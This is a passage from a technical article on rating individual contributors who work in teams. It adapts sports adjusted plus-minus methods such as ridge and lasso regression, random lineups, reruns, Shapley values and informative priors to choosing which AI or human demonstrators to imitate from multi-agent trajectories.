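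Now add ten trajectories of A without B, which score 6 above the general level, and ten of B without A, which score exactly at it. The equations become

80A + 50B = 360 and 50A + 80B = 300

and the ratings are 3.54 for A and 1.54 for B. Adding the two equations gives the sum, and subtracting them gives the difference. The sum has d² = 110 and keeps 85% of its true size, since 110/130 = 0.85. The difference has d² = 10 and keeps only 33%, since 10/30 = 0.33. So A comes out two points better than B instead of six. With 20 trajectories apart for each of them, the difference would keep half its size, and it would take 180 each to keep 90%.

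The Bayesian reading also gives the uncertainty in the equal ratings. Suppose true ratings have a standard deviation of 3 points. Before any scores come in, the sum and the difference of A's and B's ratings each have a standard deviation of 4.2. After the 50 joint trajectories, the standard deviation of the sum falls to 1.7, but that of the difference is still 4.2. Adding the ten trajectories that each demonstrator has without the other lowers it to 3.5. A rater who publishes 2.5 and 2.5 without this uncertainty makes A and B look equal when nobody has measured the difference between them.

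Fresh data would not reveal the problem, because A and B would get equal ratings every time. Macdonald reports that ridge ratings generally agree better from one season to the next than least-squares ratings do. That agreement is desirable when rating a whole league, but for two players who are always together, it comes partly from the penalty. Ridge regression makes their ratings stable without adding any information about how to divide the credit between them.

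Real partnerships are seldom this symmetrical, and the split need not be equal. In Jacobs's ratings for 1984–96, Jordan ranks first with +8.86, while Bill Cartwright, who shared most of his stretches with Jordan and Pippen, ranks 997th out of 1,012 with −2.35. Cartwright's rating for the 1991–92 season alone is 0.00. Jacobs attributes the low ratings of Jordan's teammates partly to the overlap, because so much of the credit goes to Jordan that little is left for anyone who played beside him.

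### Lasso

Lasso replaces the squares in the penalty with absolute values, so the penalty becomes λ Σ |bᵢ|. When A and B are always together, ratings of 5 and 0, 2.5 and 2.5, or 0 and 5 all have the same penalty. Who gets the credit can then depend on a small accident in the data or the order in which the software handles the columns. Kharrat and colleagues prefer ridge regression for this reason. It gives k players who are always together the same rating, roughly 1/k of what one of them would get if he alone represented the group, whereas lasso tends to give one player all the credit and set the others' ratings to zero.

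Gramacy and colleagues nevertheless use lasso for their main hockey ratings because they want to find the few players who clearly stand out, and lasso leaves most of the league at zero. They acknowledge that it will often set one of two inseparable players to exactly zero. Lasso can also do well when the data include some trajectories where the teammates work apart. With ten such trajectories for each demonstrator, a moderate lasso penalty would put B at exactly 0 and A slightly below 6, which is nearer the truth than ridge regression gets, but this result depends on B really being average.

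Bajons and Hornik point out that a list of mostly zero ratings is of little use to a football club looking for a good, affordable player. Such a list is also risky for choosing demonstrators, because a zero may mean either that someone is average or that a teammate received all the credit for their joint work. A developer who drops everyone rated zero could therefore lose the better of two teammates. The elastic net is a compromise that adds the ridge and lasso penalties together. *Rating Players of Counter-Strike* (2024) uses both ridge regression and the elastic net to rate players of a team-based video game.

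### Sill's test on NBA games

Sill provided the best-known evidence for ridge regression in sport. He used three seasons of NBA data, from 2006–07 to 2008–09, and held out the games of March and April 2009 for a final test. Using ratings fitted to earlier games, he predicted the net points per 100 possessions in every stretch of each test game, given who was on the court. He converted these predictions into points and added them up to predict the final margin. He measured error with the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual margins.

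Always predicting a home win by the average 3.61 points, regardless of who played, would give an error of 12.58. Sill's results were as follows.

| Method | Data | λ | Test error (points) | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average home margin | None on players | – | 12.58 | 0 |
| Least squares | One season | 0 | 12.76 | Below 0 |
| Least squares | Three seasons | 0 | 12.01 | 8.8% |
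| Ridge | One season | 2,000 | 11.54 | 15.9% |
| Ridge | Three seasons | 3,000 | 11.47 | 16.9% |

With one season of data, the least-squares ratings predicted games worse than using no ratings at all. Adding two more seasons helped a good deal, but ridge regression with one season still predicted better than least squares with three. With the ridge penalty, the extra seasons made little difference.

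Sill weights each stretch by its number of possessions, so λ = 2,000 amounts to giving every player 2,000 imaginary possessions in which he made no difference. Sill uses the relation λ = σ²/τ² to calculate that λ = 2,000 corresponds to a prior with a standard deviation of 3.32 points per 100 possessions, and λ = 3,000 to one of 2.71. Both pairs imply a noise variance of about 22,000, or a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 points for a single possession. With a prior standard deviation of about 3, 95% of players should lie between −6 and +6, which Sill considers reasonable.

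The penalty changed individual rankings substantially. In the one-season ratings, it moved Steve Blake from the 22nd percentile of the league to the 73rd, and Delonte West from the 38th to the 87th. These jumps show that the least-squares ranking was unreliable, though they don't prove that the new positions are right.

Sill thinks collinearity is only part of the explanation. The wider problem is overfitting: a model with hundreds of ratings fits the luck in past games as well as the skill. Ridge regression reduces this error even for players whose lineups vary. The test therefore supports the ratings as a whole much more than how they divide credit within a pair. If two teammates also play together throughout the test games, the predicted margin depends only on the sum of their ratings.

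Sill's result has held up over many more seasons. Watts, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner ran a similar test on 16 NBA seasons in *Dummy RAPM* (2026), fitting ridge ratings to each season's games through February and predicting the margins in March and April. The two versions of their ratings explained, on average, 17.3% and 17.8% of the variance in those margins. The ratings leave most of the variation in single-game margins unexplained, even when the forecaster knows exactly who played and for how long.

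### Choosing the penalty strength

The noise variance and the true spread of skill are rarely known in advance, so most analysts choose λ by cross-validation:

1. Set some data aside for a final test, preferably the most recent.
2. Divide the rest at random into, say, ten equal parts.
3. Fit the ratings to nine parts with one candidate λ, predict the scores in the tenth, and repeat until each part has had its turn as the tenth.
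4. Average the ten errors, do the same for every other candidate, and keep the λ with the lowest average.
5. Fit the ratings once more to all ten parts with that λ, and measure the error on the data set aside in step 1.

Sill used ten parts, while Watts and colleagues used five and kept all stretches of a game in the same part. Repeated attempts at the same task by demonstrators should also stay in the same part. Otherwise the quirks of that task would appear in both the fitting data and the test data, and a λ that is too small could look better than it is.

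Cross-validation picks the λ that gives the best predictions for the kinds of lineups in the data. It can't show how much to trust a comparison that those lineups rarely allow. In the 50 joint trajectories, the predictions depend only on the sum of A's and B's ratings, so holding some of these trajectories out can't show how to split that sum between them. The chosen λ mostly reflects the comparisons that occur often, but ridge regression applies it to all of them.

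Cross-validation can also work poorly when lineups vary too little. Gramacy and colleagues had this problem with lasso on their hockey data, partly because players with non-zero ratings in the training data often barely appeared in the held-out data. For their main ratings, they instead gave each player a separate penalty and estimated it along with the rating. They also mention a cruder option for when no reliable test is available, which is to raise the penalty until the results become unrealistic.

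Macdonald uses several criteria to choose λ. The first is generalized cross-validation, a shortcut that avoids refitting the model for every part, but the λ it gives often leaves variance inflation factors above 10. So he also plots each player's rating against λ to see where the curves settle down, and makes a rough estimate of σ²/τ² by dividing the average squared prediction error by the average squared rating. He then takes the largest λ that any of the criteria give. This is a cautious choice if the main worry is wild ratings, but a larger λ also moves the ranking closer to raw plus-minus, which gives people credit for their teammates' work.

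Values of λ from different analyses are not comparable. Macdonald's 0.5 and Sill's 2,000 differ partly because Macdonald first standardizes the columns, rescaling them to have the same spread. Standardizing weakens the penalty on players who rarely appear, so Gramacy and colleagues avoid it. Leaving the columns unstandardized seems safer when demonstrators have very unequal numbers of trajectories.

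The choice of λ affects the rankings as well as the size of the ratings. Macdonald notes that one player may be worth a goal per 60 minutes more than another by least squares, but half a goal less than the other with λ = 0.5. Cauchois therefore advises reporting λ alongside the ratings and being wary of any claim that one player is better than another based on the ratings alone. A sensible precaution is to compute the ratings for several values of λ near the chosen one and see which comparisons hold for all of them.

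### What to do with an inseparable pair

Kharrat and colleagues find it intuitively right that two centre-backs who always play together should get identical ratings. Franzmeyer and colleagues likewise say that two demonstrators who appear only once, in the same group, must receive equal credit. Equal ratings are a reasonable way to share praise, but they can mislead a developer who uses them to decide whom to imitate, because one of the two may have contributed nothing and still supply half the data.

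It is more honest to give two demonstrators who always work together a single joint rating. Replacing their two columns with one lets the regression estimate their combined contribution, which the scores measure. The developer can then keep both or drop both, knowing that the scores give no reason to prefer either. The same applies to a larger group that never splits up.

Separating them takes evidence from outside their joint scores. The most direct evidence comes from trajectories in which they work apart, ideally with randomly assigned partners. Without those, their recorded behaviour may help. For datasets that give every participant a new identifier each time, Franzmeyer and colleagues summarize how each demonstrator behaved, for instance by how often they took each action in common situations. They try many ways of grouping demonstrators with similar behaviour and choose the grouping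 whose groups differ most in Exchange Value. Everyone in a group then receives the same value. Two teammates who behave differently can be placed in different groups and compared using the scores of other group members, who worked with other partners. In tests on Overcooked and on a game about sharing a common resource, this grouping greatly reduced the error in the estimated values. It works only to the extent that people who behave alike also contribute alike, so two cooks with the same habits but different timing could still get the same rating.

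## Arranging the lineups when you can: random assignment and replays

Coaches pick lineups to win games, so the best players often play together, and raters have to separate their contributions afterward. A developer who is still collecting demonstrations can instead choose teams that make the members' contributions easier to separate, most simply by drawing each team at random. With AI demonstrators, the developer can also rerun the same task with one member changed.

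### The precision of random lineups

Suppose N demonstrators work in random teams of m over T trajectories, and their contributions are additive. Each demonstrator is in a given team with probability p = m/N. Demonstrator i takes part in about Nᵢ = Tp trajectories and shares about Nᵢⱼ = Tp(m − 1)/(N − 1) of them with any other demonstrator j.

Now take i's least-squares equation from the previous section and subtract j's. Since i and j have worked about equally often with everyone else, the other ratings cancel, leaving

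total score of i's trajectories − total score of j's = (Nᵢ − Nᵢⱼ)(bᵢ − bⱼ)

The trajectories that i and j shared appear in both totals, so they cancel as well. The left-hand side therefore contains the luck of only 2(Nᵢ − Nᵢⱼ) scores, each with variance σ². Dividing by Nᵢ − Nᵢⱼ gives

variance of (bᵢ − bⱼ) = 2σ²/(Nᵢ − Nᵢⱼ) = 2σ²(N − 1)/(N·T·p(1 − p))

What matters is how many trajectories each of the two has without the other.

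With 20 demonstrators in teams of four, 500 trajectories and σ = 10, each demonstrator appears about 100 times, including about 84 times without any given colleague. The variance of the difference between two ratings is 200/84.2 = 2.375, so its standard error is 1.54 points. Random draws are never perfectly even, which adds roughly 2%. If each demonstrator worked alone 100 times, with the same σ per score, the standard error would be 1.41. Random teams therefore lose little precision per appearance, and 500 team trajectories provide as many appearances as 2,000 solo ones.

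A standard error of 1.54 is still large enough to mislead. If all 20 demonstrators were equally good, luck alone would put the highest rating about four points above the lowest on average. Halving the standard error takes four times as many trajectories.

If the demonstrators instead work in five fixed teams of four that complete 100 trajectories each, teammates have no trajectories apart, so Nᵢ − Nᵢⱼ = 0 and the difference between them cannot be estimated. The scores determine only team totals, so the difference between members of separate teams cannot be estimated either. The team totals are quite precise, with a standard error of 1.41 for the difference between two teams.

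Random assignment mainly spreads information more evenly, rather than increasing the total. In the nineteen trajectories of A, B, C and D, the d² values for the three directions were 16, 2 and 0.95. Nineteen random pairs would give about 6.3 in every direction. The best-measured comparison becomes less precise, but the variance of the worst-measured one falls by a factor of almost seven.

Randomizing the tasks as well stops anyone from getting a high rating just because they were given easy ones. Random lineups also meet the sampling condition for Exchange Values, so the ratings still estimate a useful average even if a team's score isn't the sum of its members' contributions. But random teams will usually be worse than the best team available, and their recordings may be poorer training data, so a developer could randomize only part of the collection.

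When teams have fixed roles, the random draw happens within each role. With five planners, five implementers, five reviewers and five finalizers, each trajectory gets one of each. After 500 trajectories, the standard error of the difference between two planners is 1.41. Planners still can't be compared with reviewers, because raising every planner's rating by a point and lowering every reviewer's by a point leaves all the predictions unchanged.

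### Weidmann and Deming's team players

In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) used random assignment to measure what each person adds to a team. They first tested everyone alone on three kinds of problem: memorizing words, images and stories; finding the maximum of a hidden function; and completing visual patterns. Participants then came to a laboratory twice and worked in two groups of three on each visit, so most worked in four groups. To form each group, the researchers ranked the session's participants by individual skill, split them into thirds, and drew one member at random from each third.

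They used the members' individual scores to predict each group's result on the same kind of problem. A group's excess is its actual result minus this prediction, and a person's index is the average excess of the groups that person joined. With only one group per person, nobody could tell whether an excess came from the person or from how that particular group worked together. An excess that recurs across a person's different groups can be attributed to that person.

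The final sample in Weidmann and Deming's 2020 working paper had 255 people and 343 groups. After adjusting for individual skill at the task, they estimated that a person one standard deviation better as a team player raised the group's result by 0.127 standard deviations, about 60% of the effect of individual skill. To check this against chance, they simulated 5,000 other random allocations of people to groups, and 2.9% gave a larger effect. Without the adjustment, the effect was 0.244. A developer choosing whom to imitate would normally want the unadjusted estimate, because skill at the task also makes a demonstrator's recordings worth copying.

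The experiment is good evidence that such differences exist but much weaker evidence about who has them. Weidmann and Deming say that an index based on four groups is noisy, and they focus on the spread across people. By the variance formula, the standard error of the difference between two people with four groups each is 0.71σ. Even if luck in a group's result had a standard deviation of only 0.5, that standard error would be about 0.35, nearly three times the 0.127 they were looking for. They also tested whether the index predicted how 85 groups did on a new code-breaking task. Groups whose average index was one standard deviation higher scored 0.153 standard deviations better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.162).

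### Removing, swapping and resampling a member

If AI demonstrators are still available to run, one can repeat a task and change just one team member. Human teams can't repeat a task this way, because people remember it from their first attempt. The change in score measures different things depending on how one changes the team.

| Change to one member | What the average change in score measures |
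|---|---|
| Remove the member | The value of having this member in the team at all |
| Swap in another demonstrator | Which of the two does better in that place, with those teammates |
| Let the same member try again | Whether the recorded attempt was better than that member's usual work |

Removal is the basis of difference rewards, a long-standing method for training teams of agents. If G is the team score, the difference reward of member i is

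Dᵢ = G(whole team) − G(team without i)

In some versions, including the one David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described in 2001, a fixed default action takes i's place. Either way, each member requires one extra run, and using the same task for both runs cancels out the task's difficulty.

But the smaller team may be one that nobody would ever use. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs in which a Thinker works through a mathematics problem and a Solver writes the answer. The Solver can answer without the Thinker, but removing the Solver leaves no answer, so Li and colleagues don't calculate a removal score for that role. Compared with giving both agents the same reward, their method raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for four models under one training algorithm. Results elsewhere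 were mixed, and one of those models dropped from 57.5% to 45% on another benchmark.

Removing an agent also mixes up the value of its role with how well the agent fills it, a problem similar to the one Chen and colleagues warned about with deleting messages. A mediocre implementer would get a large difference reward if the team can't produce a program without an implementer, while an excellent reviewer might get a small reward. They also show that the bias from deleting a message is the same for every message an agent might have written at a given point, so it doesn't affect how those messages rank. But the bias differs between points in the workflow, so it can distort comparisons between agents.

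Swapping avoids both problems because the team stays complete and the comparison is between two candidates for the same position. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark this way in *Who's the MVP?*. Their agent has four parts, for planning, reasoning, acting and reflecting, and a small default model can run any of them. To assess another model, they ran all 16 combinations of default and tested model, each a usable system, and computed Shapley values, counting a part as "present" when the tested model ran it. The values depend on the choice of default model, and the number of combinations doubles with each added part, reaching 1,024 for ten parts.

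### Why resampling cannot rank demonstrators

Many recent methods for language models let the same agent try again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), for instance, looks for the step that caused a failure by resampling a step from the same model and measuring how the distribution of outcomes changes.

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) gives the clearest account of how retaining omitted agents differs from removing them. Removal deletes the omitted agents and runs what is left, while retention keeps them in the system and averages over what they might have produced. Retention therefore works for any team, including a pipeline that would break if an agent disappeared.

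In one of their examples, two agents answer a question and a router uses the first agent's answer 80% of the time. Suppose both answers are correct, and the first agent gets this question right half the time. If the first agent were removed, the router would use the second agent's correct answer, so the first agent's removal contribution is 0. Retention instead compares the first agent's correct answer with its usual performance, which would lower the expected score from 1 to 0.6, so its retention contribution is 0.4.

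Ben-Gal and Tong prove that every retention contribution is a valid training signal, meaning that it leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. Under removal, they can guarantee this only for the comparison between the full team and the team without one agent. But retention can't be used to rank demonstrators, because it measures an agent against its own average, so the agent's positive and negative contributions cancel over many attempts regardless of its skill. Resampling can therefore help a developer choose the better recordings from one demonstrator, but choosing between demonstrators requires a swap.

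### Sampled Shapley values

The sampled version of the Shapley value uses K randomly drawn orders of assembling a team of n, rather than all n! orders. It adds the members one at a time in each order and averages the K changes in score when member i joins. The estimate gets closer to the exact value as K increases. Every partial team needs a score, so the method has the same problems as removal, and it needs many more runs.

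Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, suggest simulating the partial teams by replaying the recording up to the first turn of a missing agent. From there, the remaining agents write their messages again with the same random seeds, while the missing one produces some baseline output. The paper is theoretical and has no experiments.

In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared credit rules on a task that resembles choosing training data. Teams of three GPT-5 specialists discussed rare-disease diagnoses for up to three rounds. Hu and colleagues divided credit among the contributions from 30 cases using a language-model judge's scores, difference rewards or sampled Shapley values. They then kept the quarter of the contributions with the most credit, turned them into short written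 advice and made it available to later teams.

| Credit rule | Correct diagnosis ranked first | In the top three | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores | 39% | 51% | 75% |
| Difference rewards | 40% | 53% | 74% |
| Sampled Shapley values | 35% | 49% | 75% |

Difference rewards and the judge's scores did about equally well, and a gap of one or two points means little when the advice came from so few cases. Shapley values did worse at putting the right diagnosis first. Hu and colleagues think this is because averaging over many partial teams rewards steady but minor contributions, such as integrating colleagues' comments, and dilutes credit for decisive steps. Sampling only a few orders also makes the estimates noisy. Hu and colleagues recommend difference rewards as the default, and Shapley values when fairness matters most and the budget allows.

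Another possible test is agreement with exact Shapley values. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports such a test on 50 medical questions, with three agents working independently on separate parts.

| Method | Model calls per question | Rank correlation with exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 95.9 | 1 |
| Removing one agent at a time | 54.8 | 0.575 |
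| A language model tracing who supplied what in one recording | 13.7 | 0.814 |

Tracing one recording took less computation than removal and came closer to the exact values. It needs no reruns, so it would also work for demonstrators who are no longer available. But these agents did not interact, which makes tracing easier than in most teams. Tracing also relies on a language model to judge which statements support which results.

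### Noise between runs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same team can succeed on one run and fail on the next. To measure how much this matters, Chen and colleagues tried four alternative messages at the first step of each workflow and had the team finish the task four times from each one. They then split the runs in half and compared how the halves ranked the messages. The rank correlation between halves was 0.64 for a chain of two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten.

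The drop occurred mainly because the messages' true values became nearly equal. Their variance fell from 0.077 in the two-agent chains to 0.003 in the ten-agent chains, while the noise roughly doubled. The alternatives all came from the same model, so swapping in a different demonstrator might produce larger differences. Still, four runs may give almost no information about a member whose work has little effect on the result.

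Using the same random numbers in both runs can reduce the noise. If r is the variance of run-to-run luck and ρ the correlation between the two runs' luck, the variance of the difference is 2r(1 − ρ). Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, tested this with a single agent that searches documents to answer questions. They changed one decision and reused the original random numbers for every later step. The share of decisions that got credit with the wrong sign fell from 21.7% to 6.9%.

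The same idea works for comparing different models. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) found that using the same random numbers for each model cut the number of samples needed to reach the same conclusions on standard benchmarks by up to 75%. They expect the benefit to be greatest for similar models, such as two fine-tuned versions of the same model. Their method assumes that the models share a vocabulary, which models from different companies often don't.

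Using existing records to estimate the effect of removal avoids reruns but can be even noisier. Ben-Gal and Tong tried this with three agents and a router that had learned which answers to prefer. By the end of training, learning updates based on the estimate were 15.4 times as noisy as updates based on the shared reward. The estimate divides by the router's chance of picking each agent, so it becomes noisy when that chance is tiny. With nine agents and a router that picked at random, a version of the estimate worked well, and agents trained on it beat copies trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons.

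### Choosing between reruns and random lineups

A rerun only has to regenerate the trajectory from the swapped member's first turn onward. That is one message for a finalizer and the whole trajectory for a planner. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the compute needed to value each message separately grows with the length of the recording and the number of messages.

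Restarting halfway also requires a complete record, which Chen and colleagues say must contain the inputs, outputs, versions and side effects of any tools, the contents of any memory, and the decisions about who acts next. Restoring the text is not enough if the team was using a live website that has since changed.

The value of reruns depends on how many demonstrators one wants to compare. In the example with 20 demonstrators, the standard deviation of 10 might combine 8 points from task difficulty with 6 from run-to-run luck (64 + 36 = 100). Comparing two demonstrators by swapping them on the same task removes the variation from task difficulty, so each pair of runs gives a difference with variance 72 (36 + 36). Thirty tasks, or 60 runs, give a standard error of 1.55, about the same as 500 random lineups.

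But those 60 runs compare only two demonstrators. Testing all 20 in the same place on the same 30 tasks takes 600 runs, and the ratings would apply only to that place and those teammates. Random lineups can also remove the effect of task difficulty, if several lineups attempt each task and the regression has a column for every task. With 50 tasks and ten random lineups on each, 500 runs give a standard error of about 1 point for the difference between any two demonstrators, because each run tests four members at once. Random lineups are therefore better for rating a whole pool, while swaps are more useful for choosing between two or three close candidates for a known team.

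## Rating demonstrators who appear in few trajectories

Random lineups give every demonstrator about the same number of trajectories, but existing recordings rarely do. Some demonstrators may appear hundreds of times and others once or twice, and ratings based on so few trajectories can easily be mostly luck. Six surprising players, including Richie Frahm and Jason Hart, made the top 20 of Rosenbaum's first ratings. Their standard errors were 4.3 to 6.3 points per 100 possessions, and he thought luck could explain most of their high ratings.

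Ridge regression guards against this by pulling short records hard toward a centre. To see how hard, treat everyone else's rating as known. Subtract b₀ and the teammates' ratings from each of a demonstrator's n scores, and call the average of what remains the observed mean. Then

rating = n/(n + λ) × observed mean + λ/(n + λ) × prior centre

This amounts to adding λ imaginary solo trajectories, as before, but each now scores b₀ plus the prior centre. The ratings below use an observed mean of +8 and λ = 20.

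| Trajectories (n) | Rating if the centre is 0 | Rating if the centre is −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 180 | 7.2 | 7.0 |

The centre hardly affects a rating after 180 trajectories, but after five it has four times the weight of the scores. A developer who keeps only demonstrators rated above +1 would therefore keep this demonstrator with one centre and drop them with the other. Five scores also do little to reduce the uncertainty about the demonstrator's rating. If the luck in one score has a standard deviation of 10, λ = 20 implies that true ratings have a standard deviation of 2.2 around the centre, and five trajectories lower the uncertainty only from 2.2 to 2.0.

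Most analysts shrink ratings toward the average, which is reasonable when nothing else is known. In *Modeling Player and Team Performance in Basketball*, Terner and Franks (2020) suggest shrinking toward a value that depends on playing time, because coaches give more minutes to the players they think are best. This reasoning applies to demonstrators only if somebody chose them for their skill. If a developer drew the lineups at random, or a demonstrator joined late, appearing in few trajectories is not evidence of low skill.

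### Older recordings

One remedy is to include more of the demonstrator's earlier trajectories. Ilardi and Barzilai, in *Adjusted Plus-Minus Ratings*, combined five NBA seasons and weighted them heavily toward the latest, 2007–08. Elton Brand played only 274 minutes that season, but his earlier seasons kept his standard error down to 1.66. Stephane Lasme, a newcomer, played 303 minutes and had a standard error of 4.55. Even Kevin Durant, another newcomer, had a larger standard error than Brand despite playing 2,768 minutes.

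Brand's small standard error takes for granted that he was still much the same player. Fearnhead and Taylor (2010), in *On Estimating the Ability of NBA Players*, allow for change by building a prior for each new season from the last one:

new ability = p × old ability + (1 − p) × league average + random change

Three seasons of data gave an estimate of 0.83 for p. The random change had a standard deviation of 1.23 points per 100 possessions on offence and 0.59 on defence. Last season's rating, moved slightly toward the average, thus becomes the centre, and the random change adds uncertainty.

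Old data can still mislead. Kevin Garnett ranked third in the league in 2009 when the ratings used all three seasons of data, but 13th when they used only that season. Fearnhead and Taylor think the likely cause was a knee injury that made him miss much of the season. To rate a player on one season, they ignore his older data but keep everyone else's, since knowing more about his teammates and opponents still helps to rate him. This method ranked Garnett 12th, with a slightly smaller standard error than using the single season alone.

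The best rate of decline in the weights needs to be found by testing. Basketball-Reference's simple system for projecting players' individual statistics used to weight the last three seasons 5, 4 and 3 and add 5,000 minutes of league-average play. Those numbers were partly guesses. After a closer look, they were changed to weights of 6, 3 and 1 and only 1,000 added minutes, which made the projections more accurate, including for players at the extremes.

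The football ratings in *Modeling and Prediction of the UEFA EURO 2024 via Combined Statistical Learning* (2024) also give less weight to stretches of play from older matches. *Maximizing performance with an eye on the finances* (2019) fits an age curve, so that a player's rating can rise and fall over his career.

For an AI demonstrator, a recording's age should depend more on the version that made it than on its date. If the system, the tasks and the scoring haven't changed, a recording from last year is as informative as one from yesterday. But a new version may be better or worse overnight. Fearnhead and Taylor's equation fits this case if we treat each update as a new season. Suppose the old version has a rating of +6 with a standard error of 1, which is worth about 100 trajectories when σ = 10. With p = 0.83 and a random change of 1.23, the prior for the new version is centred on about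 +5 and has a standard deviation of 1.48. This prior is worth about 45 trajectories of the new version. Even unlimited recordings of the old version would be worth only about 66.

Those figures describe how basketball players change between seasons, and an update could easily change an AI system more. In their StarCraft experiments, Franzmeyer and colleagues saved agents at the start, middle and end of training and treated them as separate demonstrators. An untrained agent's record would be a poor guide to how well the trained agent plays. To estimate p and the size of the random change for AI systems, a developer needs several demonstrators with long records both before and after an update. Without them, it is safer to rate a heavily changed version from scratch and use the old version's recordings only to rate its teammates.

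### Evidence about the individual

A newcomer has no past recordings, but there may be other evidence about what they did. Basketball has the box score, a table of each player's points, rebounds, assists and so on. Rosenbaum used it in three steps:

1. Estimate "pure" adjusted plus-minus ratings from the lineups.
2. Regress those ratings on the players' individual statistics, weighting players by minutes. The fitted values are the statistical plus-minus ratings, and they show what players with such statistics are usually worth.
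3. Blend the two as overall = a × pure + (1 − a) × statistical, with a chosen for each player to make the standard error as small as possible, but kept between 10% and 90%.

If the two ratings have independent errors, then apart from those limits the best a is

a = (statistical standard error)² / [(pure standard error)² + (statistical standard error)²]

When the pure rating from lineups has a standard error of 5 and the statistical rating has one of 2, the pure rating gets only 14% of the weight. The weights come from the one-person formula, with the statistical rating as the prior centre. Blending the two ratings removed most of the surprising names from the top 20. But the blend's standard errors partly reflect Rosenbaum's assumption that statistics miss 15% of players' true contributions, and he did not test the blend on new games.

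Omidiran (2013), in *Penalized Regression Models for the NBA*, tested several methods by fitting them to the first part of the 2010–11 season and predicting the remaining games. His regression pulls each rating toward a weighted sum of the player's box-score statistics, and it learns the weights and ratings together. It also includes a very light lasso penalty.

| Method | Wrong winner, 820 games to learn from | Average error in margin (points) | Wrong winner, 410 games to learn from | Average error in margin (points) |
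|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home team always favoured, no player ratings | 39.3% | 10.54 | 40.2% | 10.33 |
| Least squares | 33.7% | 18.05 | 40.7% | 28.97 |
| Ridge, centre 0 | 32.9% | 16.00 | 37.3% | 19.99 |
| Box-score prior | 28.5% | 10.55 | 30.5% | 11.47 |

The box-score prior picked more winners than ridge regression, and its advantage grew from 4.4 to 6.8 percentage points when there was less data, as one would expect of a good prior. But it predicted margins no better than a rule that ignores the players. Omidiran's ridge ratings also did suspiciously poorly, since Sill's clearly beat the average home margin. Omidiran's penalty may have been too weak, and if so, the prior's gain over well-tuned ridge ratings would be smaller. When Omidiran added the products of all pairs of statistics, the share of games in which the model picked the wrong winner rose to 29.5%, probably because the model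 overfitted.

### Video-game scores as a prior

Football has few goals and few substitutions, so a prior should be especially useful there. Matano, Richardson and colleagues (2018), in *Augmenting Adjusted Plus-Minus in Soccer with FIFA Ratings*, took theirs from the FIFA video game, which combines the judgments of over 9,000 scouts, coaches and season-ticket holders. In their model,

prior centre = α × (player's FIFA score − average FIFA score)

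and the regression estimates α along with the ratings. If the video game's scores said nothing about match results, α would tend toward zero and the method would return to ordinary ridge regression.

They tested the method on three English Premier League seasons by ten-fold cross-validation, and it predicted results better than either ridge regression or the FIFA scores alone. They also trained each model on the matches up to a given month and predicted results for the next two months. The FIFA scores predicted best at the start of the season, but both regressions were better by February. This is consistent with the one-person formula, in which the rating moves from the centre towards the data as observations accumulate.

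The prior also separated teammates. Players from Manchester City and Manchester United bunched together near the top of the ordinary ratings, but less so with the FIFA prior. The example of the two demonstrators who never work apart shows how this happens. A is worth 6, B is worth 0, they share 50 trajectories, and λ = 20. Ridge regression centred on zero gave them 2.5 each. Suppose solo tests suggest prior centres of +4 for A and +1 for B. The ratings become 4.4 and 1.4. The team scores raise the sum of the two ratings from 5 to 5.8, close to the true 6, but the difference of 3 between them comes entirely from the solo tests.

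### What could replace the box score

For demonstrators, the closest substitutes are solo tests, records of their actions and reviewers' grades. Each leaves something out.

Solo tests are easy to run on AI systems, and teammates don't affect the scores. But solo tests can't measure how well someone works with others, which mattered about 60% as much as individual skill in Weidmann and Deming's experiment.

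A developer might use action records to count how often an agent ran the tests, broke working code or ignored a request. To decide how much weight to give each count, the developer can do as Rosenbaum did: regress the ratings of well-documented demonstrators on the counts, then apply the resulting weights to the others. But the counts may favour visible work. Fearnhead and Taylor found that ten common game statistics explained 41% of the variation in players' offensive ratings and only 3% in their defensive ratings. The shots a good defender prevents appear in nobody's statistics. Action counts may also miss the contribution of a planner who steers the team away from a bad design, or a reviewer whose presence makes colleagues take more care.

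Reviewers can notice such things, as the FIFA scouts presumably do, but they should grade without knowing the team score. Otherwise a lucky success raises both the score and the grade, and the regression counts the same luck twice.

*Rating Players of Counter-Strike* used a common individual index as the prior but concluded that it might not be the best choice. Jacobs recommends a box-score prior for players with few recorded possessions, but warns that the old box scores are unreliable.

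### How a biased prior carries through

If the prior centre is wrong by c points, the rating from the one-person formula is wrong by c × λ/(n + λ). With λ = 20, a centre 3 points too high adds 2.4 points to the rating of someone with five trajectories and 0.3 to that of someone with 180. Part of the error spreads to teammates, because giving one member too much credit leaves less for the rest.

No amount of shared data removes the error for an inseparable pair. If the solo test results had been the wrong way round, with +1 for A and +4 for B, the ratings would be 1.4 and 4.4 and would fit the scores equally well. Terner and Franks similarly note that the ratings of players who often share the court depend on the exact prior.

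Matano and colleagues' results for 2017–18 show how much a prior can change a player's rating. Zlatan Ibrahimović, with a FIFA score of 90, rose from −0.052 to 0.183, which put him among the league's best. Andrew Robertson, with a score of 75, fell from 0.133 to 0.067. Both changes could be right, but the FIFA scores date from before the season, so they may overrate players with strong reputations and underrate those who have just improved.

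Estimating α protects against a prior that is useless for everyone, but not against one that is wrong about a particular kind of demonstrator. The estimate depends mostly on demonstrators who appear in many trajectories. If reviewers grade them fairly but underrate newcomers, α will look reasonable and the newcomers' ratings will still be too low.

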